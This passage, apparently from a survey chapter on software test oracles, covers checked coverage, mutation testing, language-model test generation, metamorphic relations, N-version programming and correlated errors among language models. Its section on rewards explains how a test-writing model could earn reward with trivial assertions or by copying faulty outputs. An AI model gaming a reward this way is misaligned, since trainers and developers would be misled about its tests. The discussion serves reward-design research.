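Checked coverage can reveal results that no test checks, but it can't show whether the checks are strong or correct. In the same example, the new assertion increases checked coverage even though a parser could return complete nonsense and still satisfy it. Similarly, the weak assertion `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) > 0` and the incorrect assertion `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 3` have the same checked coverage as the correct assertion, because the same code influences the value in each case.

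Schuler and Zeller measured seven open-source Java projects and found an average statement coverage of 67% and an average checked coverage of 43%. When they removed three quarters of the assertions at random, checked coverage fell by 23% of its original value on average, and the mutation score by 14%.

The mutation score fell less because many mutants crash. With every assertion removed, the suites still detected 54% of the mutants they had detected before. Java's own runtime checks caught most of these, for example when a mutant tried to use an object that did not exist. A mutation score can therefore make a suite's assertions look better than they are.

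This experiment does not show that checked coverage predicts how well tests detect real faults. Checked coverage is defined by assertions, so removing assertions will lower it, and Schuler and Zeller had no independent measure of oracle quality to compare it with. Their tool also missed some code that assertions did check. For instance, if a test only requires that a call throw an exception, the slice does not include the code that caused the exception.

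*Where Tests Fall Short* uses the term "oracle gap" for code that tests run but whose effects no assertion checks. *State Field Coverage* (2025) looks for a related gap by measuring, without running the tests, how much of an object's stored data the oracles inspect. In experiments with 249,027 test assertions and 273 rules about valid object states, this measure correlated strongly with the oracles' ability to detect faults.

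### More assertions in the same tests

Zhang and Mesbah, in *Assertions Are Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2015), examined how much assertions contribute to a test suite's mutation score. They used five Java projects with 5,892 tests and 24,701 assertions. In one experiment, they kept all of a project's tests but only a random subset of the assertions, and varied the size of the subset. The correlation between the number of assertions and the mutation score was at least 0.93 in every project.

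Much of this correlation is built into the method, because adding a correct assertion or another test to a suite can never reduce the number of mutants killed. The experiment does show that the number of tests is an incomplete measure of a suite's size. In JFreeChart, a library for drawing charts, suites with the same number of tests killed more mutants if they contained more assertions.

Among suites with nearly the same checked coverage, statement coverage still had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.76 with the mutation score. When Zhang and Mesbah counted only the mutants killed by assertions, the correlation fell to between 0.01 and 0.63. Running more code without checking more of it seems to help mainly by causing crashes. The faulty median does not crash, so running more code in this way would not help detect it.

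They also compared assertions written by JFreeChart's developers with assertions generated by Randoop. Samples of 100 developer-written assertions killed many mutants, while samples of 100 Randoop assertions killed hardly any. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the assertions themselves, because the developers' samples appear to have kept every call in the original test suite, and those calls can crash on a mutant and expose it without any assertion.

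The developers' assertions all passed on programs that the researchers treated as correct, so the finding that more assertions are better does not extend to a language model that writes wrong assertions.

### Choosing assertions with mutants

A tool that records outputs can easily produce too many assertions, because a few calls on one object could give it dozens of values to record, most of which add nothing. Fraser and Zeller developed a way to use mutants to choose among these assertions, in work published in 2010 and 2012. *A Literature Survey of Assertions in Software Testing*, by Taromirad and Runeson, lists this method as part of EvoSuite.

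The tool runs a test on the original program and records every value the test can observe. It then runs the same calls on each mutant. If a value differs from the original, an assertion on that value would kill the mutant. The tool keeps a small set of these assertions that together kill every mutant the full set would kill.

Suppose a class summarises the list `[1, 2, 3]` and reports a count of 3, a smallest value of 1, a largest value of 3 and a median of 2. One mutant adds 1 to the count, another sorts the list in reverse, and a third takes the median from the wrong position. Only the count assertion catches the first mutant, and only the median assertion catches the third. Reversing the list swaps the smallest and largest values, so an assertion on either one catches the second mutant and the tool can drop the other.

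This produces short tests that check values likely to change when somebody breaks the code. But the expected values all come from the original program. On the faulty median, the method might keep the assertion that expects 3 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, because that assertion kills mutants.

### Finding false passes and false fails

Jahangirova and colleagues introduced OASIs in 2016 to find both kinds of mistake in an existing oracle. According to Taromirad and Runeson, it generates tests to reveal false fails and uses mutants to reveal false passes. The results then guide repairs to the assertion.

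Suppose a developer writes a correct median function and asserts that the result is always an element of the list. Searching for a false fail means looking for an input on which the correct function violates this assertion. One such input is `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, whose median, 2.5, is not in the list. The developer can loosen the assertion to require only that the result lie between the smallest and largest elements.

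The new assertion is too loose. A mutant that always returns the smallest element satisfies it, which is a false pass. The developer could require that at least half the elements be no larger than the result, and at least half no smaller. This rejects 1 as the median of `[1, 2, 3]`, because only one of the three elements is no larger than 1. It still accepts 3 as the median of `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, so the assertion would need another repair to catch a mutant that returns the larger middle value.

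The procedure depends on knowing which behaviour is correct. On the faulty median, the original assertion holds for every list, because the function always returns an element of the list, so the search would find no false fail. If the developer had written the correct rule for even-length lists, the faulty function would violate it, and a tool that took the program as correct would report the rule as the mistake. Somebody has to compare the program with its specification before deciding whether to change the program or the assertion.

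A later tool, GAssert, automates the repair. It takes program states labeled correct or incorrect and searches for an assertion that misclassifies fewer of them. The quality of the repair therefore depends on the accuracy of those labels.

### Inputs that expose faults and answers that are right

A language model that writes a whole test can fail by choosing an input that is too easy or by predicting the wrong output. Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, measured these failures separately. They compared each test with a faulty program and a reference solution, and used three measures:

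- The attack rate is the share of tests whose input makes the two programs return different outputs.
- Output accuracy is the share of tests whose expected output matches the reference solution.
- The joint rate is the share of tests that meet both conditions. These are the fault-revealing tests.

The main experiment used 170 faulty programs that language models had written for MBPP tasks. Each passed between 50% and 95% of the reference tests, so its fault was fairly subtle. One prompt gave the model only the task description and asked for a valid test. A second prompt also included the faulty program and asked for a test that would make it fail. The researchers also trained some of the models with their method, UTGen, described below.

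| Model | Method | Attack rate | Output accuracy | Joint rate | Correct when the input exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Description only | 26.3% | 57.3% | 13.5% | 52% |
| | Asked to break the code | 39.8% | 40.8% | 14.7% | 37% |
| | UTGen | 42.0% | 58.0% | 20.2% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Description only | 25.3% | 47.3% | 11.4% | 45% |
| | Asked to break the code | 52.0% | 48.4% | 29.4% | 57% |
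| | UTGen | 56.1% | 59.2% | 34.7% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | Description only | 23.9% | 57.3% | 17.3% | 72% |
| | Asked to break the code | 54.5% | 60.4% | 33.3% | 61% |

The last column is the joint rate divided by the attack rate. This is the share of successful attack inputs for which the model also gave the right answer.

Asking the 7B model for a test that breaks the code produced better inputs but worse answers. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the joint rate rose by only about one percentage point. Two other small models showed the same trade-off. For the 32B model and GPT-4o, both measures rose, and the joint rate roughly doubled or more. But on the inputs that exposed a fault, GPT-4o's answers were right less often (61%, down from 72%), possibly because it had found harder cases.

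These results seem to conflict with *On the risk of coding before testing*, in which models detected fewer faults after seeing the faulty code. One possible reason is that Prasad and colleagues told the models to break the program, which may have discouraged them from treating it as a guide to correct behaviour. Another is that they measured single tests, while the later experiment measured whole suites. A suite written from the description can include many inputs, which partly makes up for a low attack rate. Neither experiment distinguishes between these explanations.

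UTGen trains a model on tests whose inputs expose a fault and whose expected outputs are correct. The researchers started with programming problems and solutions that were very likely correct, and had a model insert faults into the solutions. The model then proposed inputs, and they kept those for which the original and faulty versions gave different outputs. They took the expected output from the original version and had the model explain why it was right. They then trained the model to write the explanation and the test from the task description and the faulty program.

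Training improved both measures for all four models, but about two thirds of the 32B model's tests still failed to reveal the fault. Although the training used correct programs as an outside oracle, the trained models can write tests without one.

Prasad and colleagues also used the tests to judge programs. They had a model write ten solutions to each problem and three tests for each solution, then chose the solution that passed the most tests in the combined pool. With Qwen2.5 7B on HumanEval+, this method chose a correct program for 88.0% of the problems with UTGen's tests, 85.7% with tests from the prompt that asked for failures, and 85.4% with tests written from the description. A separately trained scoring model reached 83.5%, and a single solution without any judging was correct 81.6% of the time. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so UTGen's advantage over description-only tests is about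 four problems.

Wrong expected outputs were especially harmful when the tests guided repairs. An input that exposes a fault is of little use for repair if the model then changes the program to match a wrong answer. The researchers normally sampled eight expected outputs for each input and kept the most common one if it won a majority. When they skipped this step in a repair experiment on a broader set of faulty MBPP programs, success fell from 37.5% to 26.2% with UTGen's tests, but only from 34.8% to 30.8% with tests written from the description.

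Another way to reduce these errors is to have one agent design the test inputs and another calculate the expected outputs. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 178 publications, describes a system called TestChain that does this, with the second agent using a Python interpreter. The interpreter helps with arithmetic, but the agent can still misunderstand the task and run the wrong calculation.

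### Mutants as targets for a language model

A model can also use mutants to find what its tests fail to check. MuTAP, another system in the survey by Chu and colleagues, gives the model the mutants that survived its existing tests and prompts it for new tests to kill them. It reached a mutation score of 93.57% on HumanEval. Its best configuration detected 1,623 of 1,710 faulty student programs, compared with 1,155 for Pynguin, a Python tool that searches for tests in much the same way as EvoSuite.

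Meta has applied the idea to its own Android code with a system called ACH. According to Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026), in *RM-RF*, ACH generates mutants, tries to remove the equivalent ones and has a language model write tests to kill the rest. Meta applied it to thousands of classes, and engineers accepted more than 70% of the tests. Many of the accepted tests improved mutation scores without increasing line coverage.

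An earlier system at Meta, TestGen-LLM, kept a new test only if it compiled, passed repeatedly and increased coverage. That rule would have discarded the ACH tests that added useful assertions without reaching new lines. Still, an engineer's decision to accept a test is weaker evidence of its value than a fault it finds, since a test can look useful and never catch anything. Like recorded tests, these must pass on the current code, so they can only catch faults introduced by later changes.

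Running every mutant takes a lot of computation, which is a serious obstacle if a model needs feedback on each test during training. RM-RF is a language model meant to avoid those runs by predicting their results. From the source code, the existing tests and one new test, it predicts whether the enlarged suite will compile and run successfully, whether coverage will rise, and whether the suite will kill more mutants. Bruches and colleagues trained it on Java, Python and Go code, using results from actual test runs.

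They scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision P (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall R (the share of true positives that the model finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Each score is an average over the yes and no answers, weighted by how common each answer was. After training, the best model scored 0.69 for predicting successful runs, 0.76 for coverage and 0.63 for mutants, up from 0.62, 0.60 and 0.56 before training. The prediction about mutants, which would save the most computation, was the least accurate.

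RM-RF's overall estimates of how good different test writers are can look more accurate than they were, because its errors across programming languages partly cancelled out. Bruches and colleagues counted a test as useful if it ran successfully and raised coverage or the mutation score. RM-RF estimated that 33% of GPT-5's tests were useful, close to the actual 36%. But it estimated 41% for the Go tests, where the true figure was 67%, and 27% for the Java tests, where it was 7%. In reinforcement learning, a model would try many outputs and learn from a separate reward for each test, so these errors would affect what it learned. The researchers did not test RM-RF in this kind of training.

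Even perfect predictions would not solve the oracle problem, because a test that fails because it found a fault in the current code does not count as successful, while a test that enforces a fault counts as useful if it kills a new mutant.

### What to reward

The four classes of test show what different rewards would encourage. In the following table, 1 means that a test earns the reward.

| Reward for | Weak | Fault-revealing | Fault-enforcing | Invalid |
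|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on the faulty program | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Failing on the faulty program | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Passing on a correct program | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Passing on a correct program and failing on the faulty one | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding a model whenever its test passes does little to encourage demanding assertions. The model can easily earn the reward with a trivial assertion such as `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) > 0`, or by copying whatever the program returns. Checking the tests against a correct program removes the reward for copying a faulty output, but the trivial assertion still earns the full reward.

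Rewarding failures has the opposite problem, because a test that expects `median([1, 2, 3])` to be 900 fails on practically any program and takes no understanding of the task to write. Even without such a reward, most failing tests can be wrong. Chu and colleagues describe an evaluation in which the best model detected 8 of 163 real Java faults, and only 0.74% of its failing tests revealed one. That is about 135 failures for each test that revealed a fault, compared with seven to nine in Charoosaei and colleagues' experiment.

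Filtering tests after a model has written them involves a similar compromise. VALTEST predicts which tests are invalid and removes them. A stricter threshold made the remaining tests more accurate but reduced their mutation score, because it also removed some useful tests.

The last reward in the table is given only for fault-revealing tests, so it requires a correct program, which training data can supply. Deng and colleagues used reference solutions this way to train ARBITER. In UTRL, which Bruches and colleagues summarise, one model learns to write tests that catch faults in another model's programs, while the other learns to write programs that pass those tests. A small, three-billion-parameter model trained this way reportedly wrote better tests than OpenAI's GPT-4.1. CURE also trains a coder and a tester together, but without reference solutions. Training two models against each other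 is only useful if the tests are mostly right, since otherwise the model that writes programs learns to satisfy wrong requirements.

Mutants are an easy source of faulty programs for this reward, because a trainer can make thousands from one correct solution. But using only one correct solution can make the tests too strict. Suppose the task is to return the most common values in a list, in any order. For `[1, 1, 2, 2]`, both `[1, 2]` and `[2, 1]` are correct. If the reference solution returns `[1, 2]`, a test that accepts only this answer passes on the reference and kills a mutant that reverses the order. The test earns the full reward, but a judge that used it would reject a correct candidate that returns `[2, 1]`.

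Prasad and colleagues avoid this by defining a test as valid only if every correct program returns the expected output, but they checked the tests against just one reference solution. A trainer with several independently written solutions could come closer to the definition by rewarding a test only if all of them pass it, though the solutions might still share a choice the task doesn't require, such as returning the values in increasing order.

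## Checking programs without knowing the right answer

Reference solutions are available in training, but a judge usually has none when it scores new programs. Software engineers have two well-established ways to test a program when they don't know the right output. They can run it on several related inputs and check that the outputs are related in the way they should be, or compare its outputs with those of other programs for the same task.

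### Metamorphic relations

Suppose a program looks for the shortest route between two points in a large network and returns one of length 34. A tester can easily check that the route exists, but showing that no shorter route exists means solving the whole problem again. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest route back must have the same length. The tester can swap the start and the destination, run the program again and compare the two lengths. If they differ, at least one is wrong, although the tester still doesn't know the right length.

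This example comes from *Metamorphic Testing* by Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), which introduced the method. A test that reveals no error normally gets no further attention. They proposed using its input and output to build the next test, on the assumption that the program still contains a fault. In another of their examples, a program searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 for the number 25 and correctly reports position 6. Such programs repeatedly halve the list, and a common mistake is to skip an element at the split. The next tests search for 18 and 40, the numbers on either side of 25, and the faulty program reports that neither is in the list.

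The median satisfies several metamorphic relations. Reordering a list leaves its median unchanged, and negating every element negates the median. The faulty function `sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]` always satisfies the first relation because it sorts the list first, but it can violate the second. It returns 3 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, so it should return −3 for `[-1, -2, -3, -4]`. Instead it sorts the negated list into `[-4, -3, -2, -1]` and returns the element at position 2, which is −2. The test fails, revealing the fault without anyone having to work out that the true median of the original list is 2.5.

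The table shows whether four relations can expose three different faults. The last relation applies to lists of at least three elements.

| Relation | Takes the larger middle value | Forgets to sort | Returns the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the list changes nothing | no | yes | no |
| Negating every element negates the result | yes | no | no |
| Adding 10 to every element adds 10 to the result | no | no | no |
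| Raising the largest element changes nothing | no | yes | yes |

A correct median program satisfies all four relations, so none of them causes a false fail. But each one accepts some wrong programs, and adding 10 to every element exposes none of these faults. A metamorphic relation is a partial oracle whose usefulness depends on the fault, so a long list of relations can be less useful than one that suits the fault. Chen, Cheung and Yiu call their method fault-based for this reason. For a program that solves linear equations, they swap two of the equations, which should leave the solution unchanged. But the program may then divide by a different number at some step, which can expose an error in how it chooses that number.

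A relation can also be wrong for the task. If a task asks for the larger middle value, 3 and −2 are the correct answers, and the negation test would reject a correct program. A language model that writes relations still has to understand the specification, but it doesn't have to calculate an expected output, which removes one of the two sources of error in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

### Comparing programs with one another

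Davis and Weyuker named the second method in *Pseudo-Oracles for Non-Testable Programs* (1981). Someone independently writes a second program for the same task, and the tester runs both programs on the same inputs. If the task allows only one correct output and the programs' outputs differ, at least one program is wrong. If the outputs match, the tester treats them as correct.

McKeeman's *Differential Testing for Software* (1998) applies the idea to existing programs that are supposed to do the same thing, with large numbers of generated inputs. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, suit this approach well. It is hard to predict what a large random C program should print, but several teams have written C compilers that must follow the same language standard. A tester can compile one program with each compiler, run the results, and compare what they print.

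Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr did this in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Their generator had to avoid operations that the C standard leaves undefined, since two correct compilers may handle those differently. They never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a generated program, so comparing outputs worked well.

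Engineers have also built systems that compare programs' outputs during operation. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) describe two programs that control the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects and the crew follows backup procedures. In a similar Swedish railway system, the signals turn red. Both systems can respond to a disagreement without determining which program is right.

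In N-version programming, several teams write versions of a program from one specification, and the system runs all of them and uses the majority output. Some engineers also proposed testing critical software by running two versions on many inputs and assuming that any output they agreed on was correct. Both methods depend on separately written programs rarely producing the same wrong output.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

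Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with 27 students at two universities, nine in Virginia and 18 in California. Each student wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. It used 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another.

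Every finished program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers used a different set for each program, because a common set could have filtered out faults that several programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had been tested heavily in earlier work. A program counted as failing on an input if any of its 241 results, including intermediate ones, differed from the 28th program's.

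Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the others each handled more than 99% of the inputs correctly. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, that number would have been about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Programmers with different backgrounds still made the same mistakes. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault turned up at both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. For instance, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did.

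The result started a dispute with Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and three of his former students. About five years later, Knight and Leveson quoted and answered the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that their own experiments had found hardly any identical faults.

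Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than the critics' programs did in experiments with published failure rates, and that nobody had shown that a stricter process reduces joint failures. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because different faults in different parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. One of the critics later worked on a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

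Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a vote gives a wrong result only if the failing programs produce similar wrong outputs. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that can't produce a result has failed too. That is true of flight control, but Joseph's objection matters more for test oracles, because when two programs fail in different ways, their disagreement shows the tester that something is wrong. The 1,255 joint failures are therefore an upper limit on how often two programs in this experiment could have misled a tester by agreeing on a wrong answer.

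Voting still reduced failures in the experiment. According to the reply, a single program failed on 0.07% of the inputs on average and a group of three on 0.004%, about a seventeenth as many. The researchers concluded only that calculations overestimate reliability when they assume programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify this assumption for systems that must almost never fail.

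### Why separate programs fail together

Programmers don't have to influence one another for their programs to fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain the effect with inputs that differ in difficulty. Imagine a large population of programmers who could all write the program, and let θ(x) be the proportion whose version would fail on input x. If a tester picks two versions at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of this square over all inputs:

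P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E stands for the average over inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs. The second step follows from the definition of variance, E[θ²] − (E[θ])². The squared mean failure probability, (E[θ])², is what independence would give. The variance measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard.

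Suppose each program has a 50% chance of failing on each of the hardest 10% of inputs and never fails on the rest. The mean failure probability is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and its square is 0.0025. The average of θ² is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so the variance is 0.0225. Two programs fail together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent, because a failure by the first means that the input is one of the hard ones, where the second also has a 50% chance of failing.

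Suppose one of these programs is the candidate and the other is its pseudo-oracle. The candidate fails on 5% of all inputs, and the pseudo-oracle also fails on half of those. If the task has only two possible outputs, both programs give the same wrong output whenever they both fail, so comparing them misses half of the candidate's failures. A tester who assumed the programs failed independently would expect to miss only 5% of them. If the programs always give different wrong outputs when they both fail, the comparison misses none.

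A majority vote among three programs fails on an input when at least two of them fail, which has probability

3θ²(1 − θ) + θ³

The table gives this probability and the corresponding one for five programs.

| One program fails | Majority of three fails | Majority of five fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |

Voting helps on inputs that most programs handle correctly and hurts on inputs that most get wrong. In the example above, programs fail on the hard inputs exactly half the time, so a vote still fails on 5% of all inputs, however many programs vote. A calculation that assumed independence would give 0.7% for three programs.

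Eckhardt and Lee also worked through a case they considered more realistic, in which most inputs are easy and no input makes more than 10% of the programs fail. A single program fails on 0.02% of inputs. A system would need 17 programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if they failed independently. They chose these numbers as an illustration, because nobody had yet measured how difficulty varies in practice.

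Testing can also make the remaining failures more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the diversity between versions. If every candidate has passed the same example tests, their remaining faults all affect cases those tests don't cover.

### Correlated errors in language models

Language models often have overlapping training data, so they are likely to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on multiple-choice questions. One data set covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In a second data set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question,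 the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also did, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them. Using models from two companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their answers are independent.

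These errors also affect judging. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, those less accurate than the judge scored too high, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. More accurate models scored too low, because they got no credit for correct answers to questions the judge had got wrong.

The percentages don't carry over directly to code, because a multiple-choice question has a few wrong answers, some more tempting than others, while a program that returns a list of numbers can be wrong in countless ways. Two experiments from 2026 involved programs.

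### Model-written programs that fail together

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with coding agents, systems in which a language model writes, runs and revises code. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five agents and asked each model for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes on a million random inputs.

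At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. This excess is smaller than in 1986, but it probably understates how closely the failures matched, because the count doesn't distinguish inputs on which two programs fail from those on which many do. The published figures are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs all failing on the same 419 inputs. In 1986, no more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed together.

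Most of the affected programs made the same geometric mistake. The specification required them to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. These programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost on a line, the circle through them can be far larger than the smallest one. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in several of the agent systems.

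Another group of failures involved comparing angles with limited precision, where two formulas that are equal in exact arithmetic can give different answers. Ron and colleagues consider the specification ambiguous on this point. Four of the students in 1986 had trouble with the same kind of comparison, using the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. Part of the difficulty seems to come from the task, regardless of who writes the program.

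Voting still reduced failures, from a mean of 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the mean for a single program would have been about 173. On the 419 shared inputs, a random program fails about 38% of the time, and a majority vote of three fails about 31%. A vote among all 48 programs would get those inputs right, by roughly 30 to 18.

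*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered many more tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three kinds of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then simulated votes among the rest. They compared the gain from voting with the gain they would have seen if the programs had failed independently.

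| Programs in the vote | Share of the possible gain, three programs | Share of the possible gain, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 27% | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |
| All in one language | 37% | 37% |
| In at least two languages | 44% | 44% |
| All from one kind of prompt | 41% | 42% |
| From at least two kinds of prompt | 44% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most, and changing the prompt made little difference, even when the prompt asked for an unconventional solution. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) similarly concluded from the programs in the original experiment that small changes in how people develop software would do little to prevent the faults that cause joint failures. The best pair of models was GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Votes that combined their programs achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five.

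Even so, no combination of models was more reliable than the best model alone. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 means passing every test, while GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98. A judge that can identify the strongest model may get a better pseudo-oracle from it than from a vote that includes weaker ones. None of the twelve models was among the largest of 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to those.

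Nogueira and colleagues also report that failures coincide more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. Their measure of overlap rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases. But this measure also grows with the number of tests, and each problem had about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests. Converted roughly to a correlation, the measure rises only from about 0.68 to 0.77.

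Like Knight and Leveson, they counted a vote as failed when most of its programs failed, even if the wrong outputs differed. On one problem, many programs used a slow method and ran out of time on the same large inputs. They failed together, but a program that runs out of time returns no answer, so they could not have agreed on a wrong one. Both experiments therefore probably overstate how often agreement would mislead a judge. Neither reports how often the failing programs gave identical wrong outputs, which a judge would need to know.

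### When the majority output is a usable oracle

A judge can use the majority output as an oracle by running several programs on an input and taking the most common output as the expected one. This works if the correct output is more common than any single wrong output on that input. High average accuracy does not ensure this, because programs that are right on nearly every input may still share a mistake on the inputs that matter for the test.

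Suppose ten programs try to compute the median of `[1, 2, 3, 4]`. Four return 2.5, three return the larger middle value, 3, and three return the smaller one, 2. The most common output is correct even though most of the programs are wrong. If all six faulty programs instead return 3, making 3 the most common output, the judge will take it as the expected output and reject the four correct programs. The two cases have the same number of correct programs and differ only in how the mistakes are spread.

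Sampling more programs helps only if most programs in the population they come from handle the input correctly. If a model writes the larger-middle-value version 60% of the time and a correct program otherwise, a majority vote among three of its programs will be wrong about 65% of the time, and a vote among a hundred will almost certainly be wrong. More samples from one model only give a more precise picture of what that model tends to write. Adding programs from a different model can change the population, and the 2026 results suggest that this helps somewhat.

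The task must also have a single correct output for each valid input. Nogueira and colleagues excluded six problems that allowed several. If programs may return the same values in any order, a vote that compares the raw outputs would reject correct outputs in less common orders. A judge can avoid this by sorting the lists before comparing them, but only if it recognises from the task that order doesn't matter. Invalid inputs cause a similar problem because the specification doesn't define what a program should do with them.

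Disagreement between programs is more informative than agreement. Ron and colleagues mention that Valentin and others use inconsistency among a model's programs as a sign of error when no oracle exists. If each input has only one correct output and two programs disagree on a share d of the inputs, at least one program is wrong on each of those inputs, so their error rates add up to at least d and average at least d/2. Agreement doesn't set an upper limit on the error rates, because two programs with the same fault can agree on every input and be wrong on many of them.

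A judge can therefore use disagreement to find inputs worth examining, and then look for other evidence about which output is right. That evidence could be an expected value worked out from the task description alone, since reading a faulty candidate can bias it, or a metamorphic relation, such as the rule that negating the list must negate the answer. If six of ten candidates return 3 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, they win the vote, but all six break this rule by returning −2 for the negated list instead of −3. The four correct candidates return 2.5 and −2.5. This check compares each program only with itself, so it works however many candidates share the fault.

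## Combining many unreliable tests into one score

Some of a judge's tests will be wrong however carefully it works out the expected values, and it still has to choose a candidate. The test results form a pass matrix, with a row for each candidate, a column for each test, and a 1 wherever the candidate passes. Suppose a judge has four candidates for the median task and five tests. The column headings give each test's input and expected output.

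| Candidate | `[1,2,3,4]`: 2.5 | `[3,1,2]`: 2 | `[5]`: 5 | `[1,2,3,4]`: 3 | `[4,2]`: 4 | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A and B are correct programs with different code. C is the faulty `sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]`, and D is the same function without the sorting. The last two tests wrongly expect C's faulty output, but the judge isn't given that information. Under the simplest score, the number of tests passed, C ranks first. It fails only the one test that reveals its fault, while A and B fail the two wrong tests, so C passes one more test than they do.

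The row totals leave out which tests each row passes. A and B pass exactly the same tests, while C and D each have their own pattern.

### Scores that also count agreement

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, used this agreement. Their method puts candidates that pass exactly the same tests into one group and gives the group a score:

score = candidates in the group × tests they pass

A and B score 2 × 3 = 6, C scores 4 and D scores 2, so CodeT picks a correct program. In one real case from HumanEval, 61 correct programs passed 218 generated tests, while 30 programs with a mistake at a boundary passed 226. Choosing by the number of tests passed would have favored the faulty programs, but CodeT chose the correct ones.

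CodeT picked a correct program for 65.8% of the HumanEval problems when OpenAI's code-davinci-002 wrote 100 programs and up to 500 tests for each problem. A single program was correct 47.0% of the time, and choosing from the largest group of programs with matching outputs gave 55.1%. With only ten tests per problem, CodeT still reached 56.5%. For programs written by CodeGen, an older and weaker open model, CodeT's accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7% when the tests came from code-davinci-002 instead of CodeGen.

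CodeT assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently, and that two wrong programs rarely agree by chance. Programs that share a fault break the second assumption. If B had C's fault, C's group would score 2 × 4 = 8 and A would score only 3. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found such a case in a sorting task whose description mentioned the "sum" of the first and last values. Four programs wrongly added the values in between too, and their group scored highest.

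Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B4*, asked what score would be best under an explicit model of how the matrix arises. They assume that a correct candidate passes every correct test and no wrong one. A wrong candidate passes a correct test with one fixed probability and a wrong test with another. For each group, B4 supposes that its members are the correct candidates and that the tests they pass are the correct tests. It then calculates how well this explains the whole matrix:

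score = B(n₁ + 1, m₁ − n₁ + 1) × B(n₀ + 1, m₀ − n₀ + β) × B(n_x + α, N − n_x + 1) × B(n_y + α, M − n_y + 1)

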